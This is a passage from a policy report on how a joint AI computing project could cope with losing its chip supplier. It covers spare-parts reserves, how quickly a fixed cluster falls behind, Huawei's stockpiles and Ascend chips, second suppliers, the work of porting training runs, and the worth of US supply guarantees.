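However, the extra 27,000 chips would need about 40 megawatts of power. Epoch AI estimates that buildings, cooling, land and electrical equipment add $14 billion per gigawatt, so housing the chips would cost over half a billion dollars. If a site has spare power, the project should install most of its reserve and keep a smaller store of parts for repairs. Storing the reserve in a warehouse is cheaper if the site is already full.

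### How quickly a fixed cluster falls behind

Spare parts keep a project's number of working chips constant while everyone else's grows. Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the performance of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025. More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to this growth, each by a factor of 1.6 a year.

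The leaders have grown faster since then. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3 times a year. The table shows what happens to a project that matches the leader at the cut-off and then replaces every broken chip but adds none.

| Years after the last delivery | Share of the leader's performance if the leader grows 2.5× a year | Share if the leader grows 3.3× a year |
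|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 16% | 9% |
| 3 | 6% | 3% |

The slower rate may still be the better guide to the next few years. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI's Josh You calculates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

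These shares are lower than the 28% after two years implied by Abecassis and colleagues' cost projection, which leaves out the rise in performance per dollar.

Starting level with the leader is also a generous assumption. If each of the project's 100,000 chips matched 2.3 H100s, as Nvidia's B200 roughly does, the cluster would equal about 230,000 H100s. The largest data center already had the equivalent of 300,000 in June 2025, so the project would start well behind and the gap would grow.

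Spare parts barely change how far the project falls behind the leader. Without any, a 9% failure rate would leave the project with about 5% of the leader's performance after three years instead of 6%. Storing a second complete cluster, worth $3 billion to $5 billion, would double the project's capacity, but the leader doubles its own in seven to nine months, so the second cluster would delay the decline by only that long. The project would do better to run the second cluster immediately than to store it, because new chips would be about four times as fast after three years.

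Old hardware may fall behind even faster at running models than at training them. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. New chips are apparently better suited to running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests. A ministry that only needs to serve its own staff can accept this disadvantage, but a project that wants to sell its model would have much higher costs than its competitors.

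### How far better algorithms make up for old chips

A cluster with 6% of the leader's computing power produces models that are more than 6% as good as the leader's. Researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same hardware, and a cut-off project can use some of these methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how much this helps. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The scale puts GPT-4 at 1.6 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related a model's capability C to the computing F used to train it:

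C = k·log F + b

Here k is the benefit of more computing, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, and b rose by about 0.3 a year among the leading models. These values imply that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

With a fixed cluster and steadily better algorithms, the project's models would therefore improve by about 0.3 units a year. The leading models improve by 0.55 units a year because their makers also add computing power. The gap would grow by 0.25 units a year and reach 0.75 after three years, which is about 16 months of progress for the leading models. A gap of that size separated GPT-5, released in 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024.

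Sixteen months is a long time because AI progress is so fast. Ho and colleagues also convert their scale into the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. On that conversion, the leader's models could handle tasks about 16 times as long as those the project's models could handle.

The estimate is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold yearly fall in the computing needed, and the gain on fixed hardware could be 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. After three years, the project could be anywhere from three months to almost two and a half years behind.

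The result will probably fall in the worse half of that range, partly because the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested what outsiders could have gained from published work alone. They trained small models with the public recipe and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew a little less than twofold a year, far below sixfold. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, that rate gives the project only about 0.1 units a year. The tests covered only small models and the first stage of training, so they may miss much of what helps a large cluster.

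Some algorithms also help large clusters more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. They attribute 88% of the gains they could account for up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations that give larger gains as computing grows. Most other changes gave modest gains at any size. They extrapolated from models far smaller than those a cluster of 100,000 chips could train. But if the next big innovation also helps large clusters more, the leader will gain more from it than the project does.

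The best evidence for optimism comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives data on how the company's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would perform that many operations in 29 days. A cut-off project would therefore still have enough hardware for a training run of that size, even after years of failures.

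The project could also improve a model without repeating initial training, the most expensive stage. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after that stage, Radar Digital reports, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives feedback, can produce such gains.

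However, researchers also need computing for the experiments that lead to the final training run, and customers need it to use the resulting model. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, stressed that computing remains an important foundation for AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The project's whole cluster would cost as much as four to seven weeks of that spending.

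The leaders are also finding new algorithms faster, with the help of their own AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Outsiders cannot check this because METR redacted most of its evidence. If the frontier now moves at twice the pace that Ho and colleagues measured, and the project still gains 0.3 units a year, the gap after three years would be 2.4 units instead of 0.75.

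A cut-off project might get a better model by downloading one. Abecassis and colleagues point out that some models with freely available weights were only about three months behind the best closed ones in certain respects. They warn that security agencies may press companies to stop releasing such models as the models become more dangerous. While releases continue, a project with old chips may gain more from running and adapting someone else's model than from training its own. Its spare parts would then matter mainly for keeping that model available to users.

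### Huawei's stockpile

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, built the best-known reserve of chips. The US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List in May 2019. On May 15, 2020, Commerce extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. Factories had until September 14 to finish and ship the chips they had already started. In August, Commerce extended the rule again to stop Huawei from buying other companies' standard chips instead.

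Huawei had started stockpiling early. At the end of 2019 its inventories, including finished products, were worth about 167 billion yuan (over $23 billion), roughly three-quarters more than a year earlier. Nikkei reported in May 2020 that the company held up to two years' supply of its most important American chips, mainly Intel processors for servers and Xilinx programmable chips for telecommunications equipment. Huawei then used the last 120 days to collect as many of its own Kirin phone processors as TSMC could make.

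The reserve lasted about two years, but only because Huawei sold far fewer phones. Press reports put TSMC's deliveries of the newest processor, the Kirin 9000, at about 8.8 million, enough for about two weeks at Huawei's 2019 rate of 240 million phones a year. Shipments fell to 189 million in 2020 and to around 35 million in 2021. Part of the drop came from Huawei's sale of its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020. Huawei sold Honor because it could not get parts either. Revenue from consumer products halved in 2021. By the third quarter of 2022, the research firm Counterpoint no longer found any of Huawei's own processors in new phones.

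Huawei's telecommunications equipment business did much better, with revenue from network operators falling by only about 7% in 2021. Base stations sell for far more than phones, and Huawei needed far fewer of them, so the same reserve could support that business for longer.

In August 2023, almost three years after the deadline, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. The stockpile had kept the phone business running, though at a fraction of its former size, for most of the time it took to find a replacement supplier.

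Huawei built a second reserve, of AI chips, because SMIC could not make enough of them after taking over production of the Ascend 910, Huawei's main accelerator, from TSMC. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had produced more than two million pieces of Ascend silicon for front companies that passed them to Huawei. Chinese buyers also stocked up on Korean high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024.

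These reserves let Huawei keep selling accelerators but did not keep it level with Nvidia. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

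A joint project's reserve would last longer than Huawei's because a cluster uses up a spare only when something breaks, while every phone needed a new processor. But the project might have less time to prepare. Huawei had a year between its listing and the new rule, then another 120 days. A project that received an is-informed letter would have no time, so it would have to build its reserve while relations with the supplier were good.

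### What stands in the way of a reserve

Nvidia would have to agree to sell the extra chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that both GPUs and memory chips are scarce. The project will get spares most easily by including them in the original order, when it has the most to offer the seller.

Member governments may dislike the cost, because a $1.5 billion reserve ties up money that could have paid for researchers, electricity or a larger cluster. If they borrow the money at 4%, the interest is about $60 million a year. Obsolescence costs more, since a spare left unused for three years will have lost most of its value.

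American export rules still apply to a chip in storage. If a project keeps all its spares in France and needs some in Japan, the shipment is a re-export, and a new restriction could block it. Server builders often hold spare parts for their customers. If the U.S. Commerce Department required a license for deliveries to the project, even a builder in the same country as the project would probably need American permission to hand over parts from its own warehouse. The project should therefore own its spares outright and keep them beside the machines they are meant for.

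A large stock of unused chips also looks suspicious. Unused chips could be smuggled out without being missed, and location checks that depend on signals from a running chip cannot find one in storage. Officials might reasonably ask why an ally expects to be cut off, and whether it plans something that would justify a cutoff. Secrecy would make these suspicions worse, so the members could declare the reserve in the supply contract, seal it and let inspectors count it. India was similarly open when it negotiated for a reserve of nuclear fuel.

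Given these limits, a reserve of about 9,000 accelerators seems a better purchase than 27,000. It would cost $270 million to $450 million and last three years if 3% of the chips fail each year, or one year if 9% do. At the 9% rate, the cluster would then shrink to about 84,000 chips by the end of the third year. The smaller reserve is therefore enough to outlast a delayed license or a trade dispute, and to keep hospitals and ministries supplied with a working model for several years. The other 18,000 chips would cost up to $900 million and would mainly prevent a 16% loss in a cluster that already had a tenth or less of the leader's performance.

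## Can a second chip supplier take over?

A project needs new chips to keep up with its competitors, because spare parts only keep an old cluster running. If it has lost its supplier for good, it needs a second source, which is another supplier whose product can replace the first one's. Accelerators are harder to replace than Akkuyu's switchgear because each comes with its own software, and because most of the companies that make good ones are subject to the same government.

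A useful second supplier must offer chips that can train and run large models, in the quantities the project needs, and must be beyond the supplying member's legal reach. No supplier currently meets both requirements.

| Supplier | Can it do the work? | Can Washington stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Yes, under the same rules as Nvidia |
| Google (TPU) | Yes, but mostly for rent | Yes, and rented chips can stop at once |
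| Amazon (Trainium) | Yes, but mostly for rent | Yes, and rented chips can stop at once |
| European designs | They can run models, in small numbers | Yes, through design software and foreign factories |
| Japanese designs | They can run models and train small ones | Yes, through design software and foreign factories |
| Korean designs | They can run models, in growing numbers | Yes, through design software and factory equipment |
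| Huawei (Ascend) | Yes, after much engineering and in limited numbers | It cannot stop Huawei's shipments, but it can punish the buyer |

### A second American supplier

AMD, Google and Amazon all make chips that can train large models. *AsyncHZP* (2025), a paper on training software, notes that Google trained its Gemini model entirely on its own accelerators, called TPUs. AMD's chips power some of the world's fastest supercomputers, including LUMI in Finland, where researchers trained Poro, a Finnish and English language model with 34 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

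AMD is a more practical supplier than Google or Amazon for a project that wants to own its cluster, because those two mostly rent out accelerators in their own data centers. Google has, however, begun to supply some to other companies.

None of them would help much if the US government restricted exports. US export rules identify advanced chips by their performance, whoever makes them. In August 2022 the government told both Nvidia and AMD that they needed licenses to sell their best accelerators to China. In April 2025 it extended the requirement to the weaker chips that each company had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and the two companies announced this within a day of each other. The Commerce Department relaxed its policy in January 2026. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the change made both Nvidia's H200 and AMD's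 MI325X eligible for case-by-case review, because it covered any chip below certain limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth.

A second American supplier does protect a project against trouble at one company. Nvidia might give other customers priority, raise its prices or discover a design flaw, as it did in 2024 with its Blackwell chips. A project that could also use AMD's chips could then buy those instead. But the protection is incomplete, because both companies depend on the same few memory makers and on TSMC, so an earthquake in Taiwan would affect them both.

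### European, Japanese and Korean designs

Several companies outside the United States and China design AI chips, but most of these chips are for running models. FuriosaAI, a South Korean company, sells one called RNGD that performs up to 512 trillion calculations a second at 8-bit precision, about a quarter of the H100's speed. It uses much less power than an H100, which makes it attractive for running trained models. Rebellions, another South Korean company, also focuses on chips for running models.

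Europe is further from having a replacement supplier. SiPearl's Rhea1, the best-known product of the EU's effort to design its own supercomputer processors, is a general-purpose processor and cannot replace a GPU. The French company Vsora has designed an accelerator for running models, and the EU-backed DARE project started work on European AI and supercomputing chips in 2025 with a budget of €240 million. Japan's Preferred Networks has trained models on its own MN-Core chips, but on a small scale. Even the successor to Fugaku, Japan's national supercomputer, will combine a Japanese processor with Nvidia GPUs.

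These designs also depend on the United States, partly because the engineers behind them mostly use design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, a German-owned business based in the United States. In May 2025 Commerce told all three companies that they needed licenses to supply China, and it lifted the requirement about five weeks later. A European designer under the same restriction could keep ordering a chip it had already finished, but it would have trouble designing the next one.

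Fabrication is the more immediate weakness. TSMC makes the chips for FuriosaAI, SiPearl and Vsora, and Samsung makes those for Rebellions. Both use American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule can cover a chip that a French company designs for a French customer. In October 2022, TSMC reportedly stopped making the flagship accelerator of Biren, a Shanghai company, in response to new American rules. Rapidus, a new Japanese chip factory, would not solve the problem, because it relies on American machines and IBM technology.

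Washington would still find it harder to act against a European chip than to hold up an Nvidia delivery. It would have to openly order a Taiwanese company not to serve a European one, probably with a new rule, and would risk retaliation from its allies. A European or Korean chip therefore offers some political protection even though American law can reach it. That protection could disappear if an American company bought the designer. Meta reportedly offered $800 million for the Korean designer FuriosaAI in 2025, but FuriosaAI turned it down.

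For now, the best use of these chips is to serve a model the project has already trained, which would free the Nvidia chips for training.

### What it takes to move a training run

Any accelerator with enough memory can load a model's weights, because they are just numbers. The difficulty in switching suppliers is the software needed to run the model on a particular chip.

The engineers begin with kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Nvidia and its customers have spent almost twenty years writing fast kernels. Common operations usually have a kernel on every serious accelerator, but the newest operations often do not. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes the further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend 910C. A single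 training step ran more than 206,000 kernels. About a quarter of the computing time went to sparse attention, a recent method in which a model examines only the most relevant parts of a long text. The sparse attention kernels spent most of their time moving data while the chip's arithmetic units were idle.

A compiler then translates the program into instructions for the chip and combines small operations into larger ones. If the new chip's compiler cannot handle an operation, the program may fall back to a slower method or crash.

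The chips also have to exchange results, using software called a communication library. In the Shenzhen team's profile, communication took 52% of the chips' working time. The best way to arrange this traffic depends on how the maker wires the machines together. Huawei groups its chips into "SuperPoDs", with very fast links inside each one and slower links between them. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, reports that keeping the most frequent traffic inside each SuperPoD helped shorten a training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. Engineers who had tuned a program for Nvidia's network would have to tune it again for Huawei's.

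A program that runs on a second supplier's chips may still produce wrong results. Two kinds of chip round numbers differently and add them in a different order, and these small differences can accumulate over weeks of training. Engineers therefore train the same model on both platforms and compare the loss, a measure of the model's errors, at each step. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), also from China Telecom, describes a project using thousands of chips, where the losses on two platforms diverged substantially before the main run began. Without this comparison, the team might have found the problem only after spending millions of dollars.

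The check succeeded for Ling 2.0, a family of Chinese models trained partly on Nvidia's Hopper chips and partly on others. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the average difference in loss stayed within one part in a thousand. The loss rose for the first 1,000 steps of the comparison, partly because the team had not loaded the optimizer state, the record of recent adjustments that guides the next ones. A project that had to switch chips mid-run would need to transfer that record along with the weights.

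Finally, the staff have to learn the new tools, including which error messages matter, which features to avoid and whom to ask. They have usually learned these things on Nvidia's chips.

AI can now do part of this work. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tested how well AI agents write kernels for Nvidia's chips and five other platforms. Claude Code, an American coding agent, wrote correct kernels 83% to 96% of the time, depending on the platform. For the same 110 operations, it wrote 1.27 to 2.06 times as much text for the other platforms as for Nvidia's, and took up to twice as long, with the slowest platform taking 18 hours instead of nine. That is still far less than the months human engineers might need, and agents have improved since July. However, correct kernels can still be slow. On one platform, the speed of Claude Code's kernels fell from 0.86 to 0.18 times that of the benchmark's reference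 code.

A cut-off project might also be unable to use the best agents. Foreign users lost access to two American models within hours of the letter to Anthropic in June 2026, and the government that sent it would also be the one withholding the chips. The project could instead use an agent with freely available weights, but some of these had more trouble with unfamiliar chips. An agent based on the Chinese model GLM-5.0 wrote correct kernels 87% of the time for Nvidia's chips and 25% of the time for chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a small Chinese maker.

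### Tianhe-2 and its missing Intel chips

China has the most experience of moving to other chips because it was forced to. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou that became the fastest in the world in June 2013, running at 33.9 petaflops (quadrillion calculations a second) on the standard test. Most of its speed came from 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators, and NUDT planned to install newer ones in 2015 to raise its theoretical peak from 55 to about 100 petaflops.

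In August 2014 Commerce told Intel it needed a license to ship the chips, then refused to grant one. In February 2015 Commerce added NUDT and three Chinese supercomputing centers to the Entity List, saying it believed they had used Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine in work on nuclear explosives.

NUDT replaced the Intel accelerators with its own, the Matrix-2000. It announced the plan in July 2015 and expected to finish the following year, but did not present the upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, until September 2017. Tianhe-2A entered the world rankings in June 2018 at 61.4 petaflops, with a theoretical peak of 100.7. Summit, an American machine, was twice as fast in the same rankings. NUDT had reached its original target about two to three years late.

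This was a quick recovery for a team that had to produce its own accelerator, but NUDT had been designing processors for years before the refusal. It also kept its existing Intel main processors and replaced only the accelerators. Another Chinese team had meanwhile finished Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors throughout and took first place in June 2016 with 93 petaflops. The refusal delayed one machine but did not stop Chinese supercomputing. A joint project whose member states had no accelerator in development could not expect to recover so quickly.

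### How well does Ascend train models?

Huawei's Ascend is the only accelerator from outside the United States with a record of training very large models. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (April 2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters that the company trained on Ascend chips without a single loss spike, a sudden jump in errors that often disrupts large runs. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025) describes a model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei wrote that this model performed comparably to DeepSeek's R1, then one of the best open models.

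Other companies have since used the chips on a similar scale. China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek's largest model. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, describes it as the largest model yet trained on Chinese chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*, says it was trained on Huawei's chips. Ascend chips can therefore now train large models as well as run them.

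However, getting good performance takes a lot of work. Engineers measure performance by utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful training. Huawei raised this from 18.9% to 30.0% for Pangu Ultra MoE. The Shenzhen team got 11.67% with the publicly available software for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 34.22% after reworking the kernels, the communication and the division of work among the chips. Meta reported 38% to 43% on Nvidia chips for the largest Llama 3 model, which has a simpler design. A project that had just moved to Ascend might therefore get only a third of the computing that it could later get from the same chips.

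Some of these gains came from changing the model to suit the chip. Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs before choosing one for Pangu Ultra MoE. China Telecom reduced its model from 60 layers to 45 wider ones, because Ascend is strong at multiplying large tables of numbers and weaker at the smaller steps between layers. The change made training about 10% faster. A project that lost its supplier halfway through a run would already have chosen a design for Nvidia's chips, and changing it would mean restarting training.

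Most of these results come from Huawei, its partners or a state-owned company, all of which have reasons to publicize success, and failures are less visible. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, with encouragement from the Chinese authorities. The company could not complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office, and went back to Nvidia chips for training.

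*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) gives an independent account of the difficulties, based on work with 16 Huawei Ascend chips at a university in Shenzhen. Just running two existing models required 12 changes to the software that connects the chips to vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Yu also had to turn off several features that would have made the models faster, because they caused errors or crashes. One bug corrupted the output in the middle of the model while everything appeared to work.

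The chips kept failing under heavy load, with error codes that were little help in finding the cause. An outside program had to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when necessary. With one of the models, total output peaked at about four simultaneous request streams and fell beyond that. Both models eventually worked correctly, and Yu concludes that most of the cost comes from engineering rather than hardware. The study deliberately used difficult models and an early version of the software, so a simpler model or a later version should cause less trouble.

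### DeepSeek's return to Ascend

DeepSeek itself now uses Ascend for part of its business. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its programming tools on September 30, 2026. On December 1, it published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The system already handles large numbers of real users. *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that, with requests averaging about 98,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), the typical wait for the first token of an answer is 277 milliseconds. Each user then receives about 138 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone can read.

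These results are far better than Yu's, which shows how much a strong engineering team can get from the same family of chips. The release came about 16 months after the report of DeepSeek's failed training attempt. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, perhaps 2027. They point out that DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing it needs, while Huawei lacks a leading AI laboratory to prove its chips, so each has a strong reason to help the other. A foreign project would benefit from the published code but could not count on the same attention from Huawei's engineers.

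### Who would get the chips?

Even if Huawei's Ascend chips worked as well as Nvidia's, Huawei could not supply enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Chinese companies are themselves short of computing power. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax gave its new M4 model only 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint.

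Memory is one of the main reasons for the shortage. According to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026), no Chinese manufacturer yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, and Huawei has not named the source of the memory it uses. Huawei plans to present a memory design with twice as many data connections in a given area as the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce (TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026)), but someone still has to manufacture it. Shan and Patel report that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet their target specifications, so the company sells the weaker ones together in slower products.

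The memory shortage has raised the price of an Ascend 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. Huawei's announced speed for the card at 8-bit precision is about half that of an H100. A project would need roughly 460,000 cards to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which equal about 230,000 H100s. The cards would cost $17 billion before servers and networks, while the entire original cluster cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

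A smaller purchase is more realistic. Ten thousand cards would cost about $370 million and could serve the project's model to the member governments, but would add little to its training capacity.

### The political price of Chinese chips

The US government cannot stop Huawei from shipping Ascend chips, but it claims that buyers may break American law by using them. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department published guidance on three models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It argued that Huawei had probably designed them with American software or had them made with American equipment, without the required license. Under a provision called General Prohibition 10, anyone who knows of such a violation may not buy, use, service or otherwise deal in the product, in any country. The penalties include fines, prison and the loss of access to American exports.

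The Commerce Department first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. After the Chinese government protested, the department soon softened the announcement to a warning about the risks, but it did not change the guidance itself. The guidance exempted people who acquire a chip only to analyze what it can do, so a laboratory could test one, but a project could not safely build a cluster.

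Losing American exports would be a bigger concern for a joint project than a fine. If the project kept 100,000 Nvidia chips and added 10,000 Huawei chips as a backup, the Huawei chips could give the US government a reason to stop updates, repairs and deliveries for the Nvidia chips.

Governments have already responded to this pressure. A few days after the guidance, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with Ascend chips, but withdrew the remarks within about a day. According to Fudan University's analysis, the United Arab Emirates accepted the removal of Huawei equipment as part of its arrangements with Washington for Nvidia chips. Both governments wanted to keep buying American chips, and most members of a joint project would too.

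The draft State Department letter of August 2026 warns against joining rival coalitions, which would extend US pressure from equipment to coalition membership. US officials addressed it to 35 countries, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The draft did not name China or mention buying chips, but an American official said that countries "can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both coalitions. If a joint project included a member of the Chinese organization, or bought its chips through that organization, its other members could be forced to choose between the two coalitions.

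China could also cut off a customer. It has restricted exports of critical minerals during its trade dispute with the United States, and it was considering limits on foreign access to its best AI models when Reuters reported on the letter.

### Preparing early or switching later

A project can prepare to change suppliers without buying a second full cluster. China Telecom did its performance studies on 1,024 chips before it trained the model on 8,192, and the Shenzhen team used a cluster of at least 1,000 chips, according to Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. A test cluster of about 1,000 chips therefore seems large enough to find most of the problems. At $40,000 per chip, it would cost $40 million. Sixty engineers at $400,000 a year would add $72 million over three years. The total would be about $110 million, or under 3% of the price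 of a $4 billion main cluster.

Suppose an unprepared project buys a new $4 billion cluster from another supplier after a cut-off. The cluster's useful output starts at a third of its eventual level, as the Shenzhen team's did, and rises steadily to the full level over a year. The project loses the equivalent of four months of full output. If a prepared project starts at two-thirds and reaches the full level in six months, it loses one month. With the cluster's cost spread over a useful life of five years, the three months saved are worth about $200 million.

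On these figures, preparation is worth its cost only if the project is more likely than not to change suppliers within the three years. But the calculation leaves out the effects on prices and competition. Nvidia has more reason to offer a discount to a customer that can credibly buy from AMD, and 3% off a $4 billion order would cover the whole cost of preparation. If the leading clusters grow 2.5-fold a year, a three-month delay reduces the project's relative position by about a fifth, a loss that later spending cannot reverse.

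Using two platforms every day takes more work than keeping one in reserve, because engineers have to test every change on both. Anthropic, which serves its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, reported in September 2025 that three faults had made its models' answers worse for several weeks. One came from a bug in the compiler for Google's TPUs, and another made some TPU servers insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The company found the faults hard to diagnose partly because they affected the platforms differently. A smaller team would probably do better to train on one platform and serve some users on the other.

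A European project may have to support two chip suppliers, since the Jupiter supercomputer uses Nvidia's chips and LUMI uses AMD's. A laboratory that pools such public computers, as the European Future AI Initiative intends to do, will need to support both from the beginning. This protects it well against trouble at either company, at almost no extra hardware cost.

Preparing for a decision by the US government is harder, because the project would need to practice on a platform that Washington could not withhold. Huawei's Ascend is the only large one, and building a test cluster with it could provoke the cut-off that the project is preparing for. The project could still write its most important kernels in a language that works on several chips, such as TileLang, an open-source language that supports Nvidia and AMD and was among the tools DeepSeek released for Ascend in September. Engineers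 would then have less to rewrite if they had to move to Huawei's chips, and they would not need to own any in the meantime.

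## What are promises of continued supply worth?

A supply guarantee is a promise by the supplying member to keep licensing, delivering or maintaining hardware. It costs far less than a stockpile and, unlike using a second supplier, doesn't require the project's engineers to learn another company's chips. The United States has made such promises in several forms, from a sentence in a trade statement to a 30-year nuclear agreement. It has ended or rewritten some of the strongest, usually without accusing the buyer of breaking the terms.

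### A statement of intent to the European Union

The European Union and the United States published the weakest kind of promise on August 21, 2025. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025), the EU "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centers and plans to adopt technology security requirements in line with those of the United States. The United States "will endeavour to facilitate such exports once such requirements are in place".

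The United States promised only to "endeavor," or try, and it does not have to do so until it is satisfied with Europe's security rules. The two sides set no delivery dates and did not mention spare parts, repairs or software. Their language is firmer elsewhere in the text, where the United States "commits" to a 15% tariff on most European goods. The German Marshall Fund (2025) notes that the framework as a whole is not legally binding.

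Europe's side of the deal, $40 billion, would buy a million accelerators at $40,000 each, including servers and network. That is about twice as many as the five planned gigafactories need. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, presented the purchase as a steady source of chips for Europe, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025).

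Europe's access at the time depended on Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce its worldwide license requirement for most countries, which was an even weaker assurance than the joint statement. Commerce still described the arrangement that way in July 2026, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The joint statement would not have prevented Commerce from publishing the worldwide rule it had drafted early that year. American officials could have answered European complaints by saying that they were still endeavoring, which was all the statement required.

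### Chips in return for investment in the UAE

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) obtained better terms in a May 2025 deal by promising to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. The deal allowed it to buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the two sides were to match each other's contributions dollar for dollar, and that a fifth of the chips would go to G42, an Emirati AI company.

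The chips came slowly. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* reported that Commerce issued the first licenses in the autumn of 2025, after the UAE had made concrete plans for an equal amount of investment, and only for American companies with data centers there. G42 had to wait until November, when Commerce allowed it up to 35,000 chips if it met security and reporting requirements, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The first chips under the deal reached the UAE in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. By then a full year had passed, in which the UAE could in principle have bought half a million chips.

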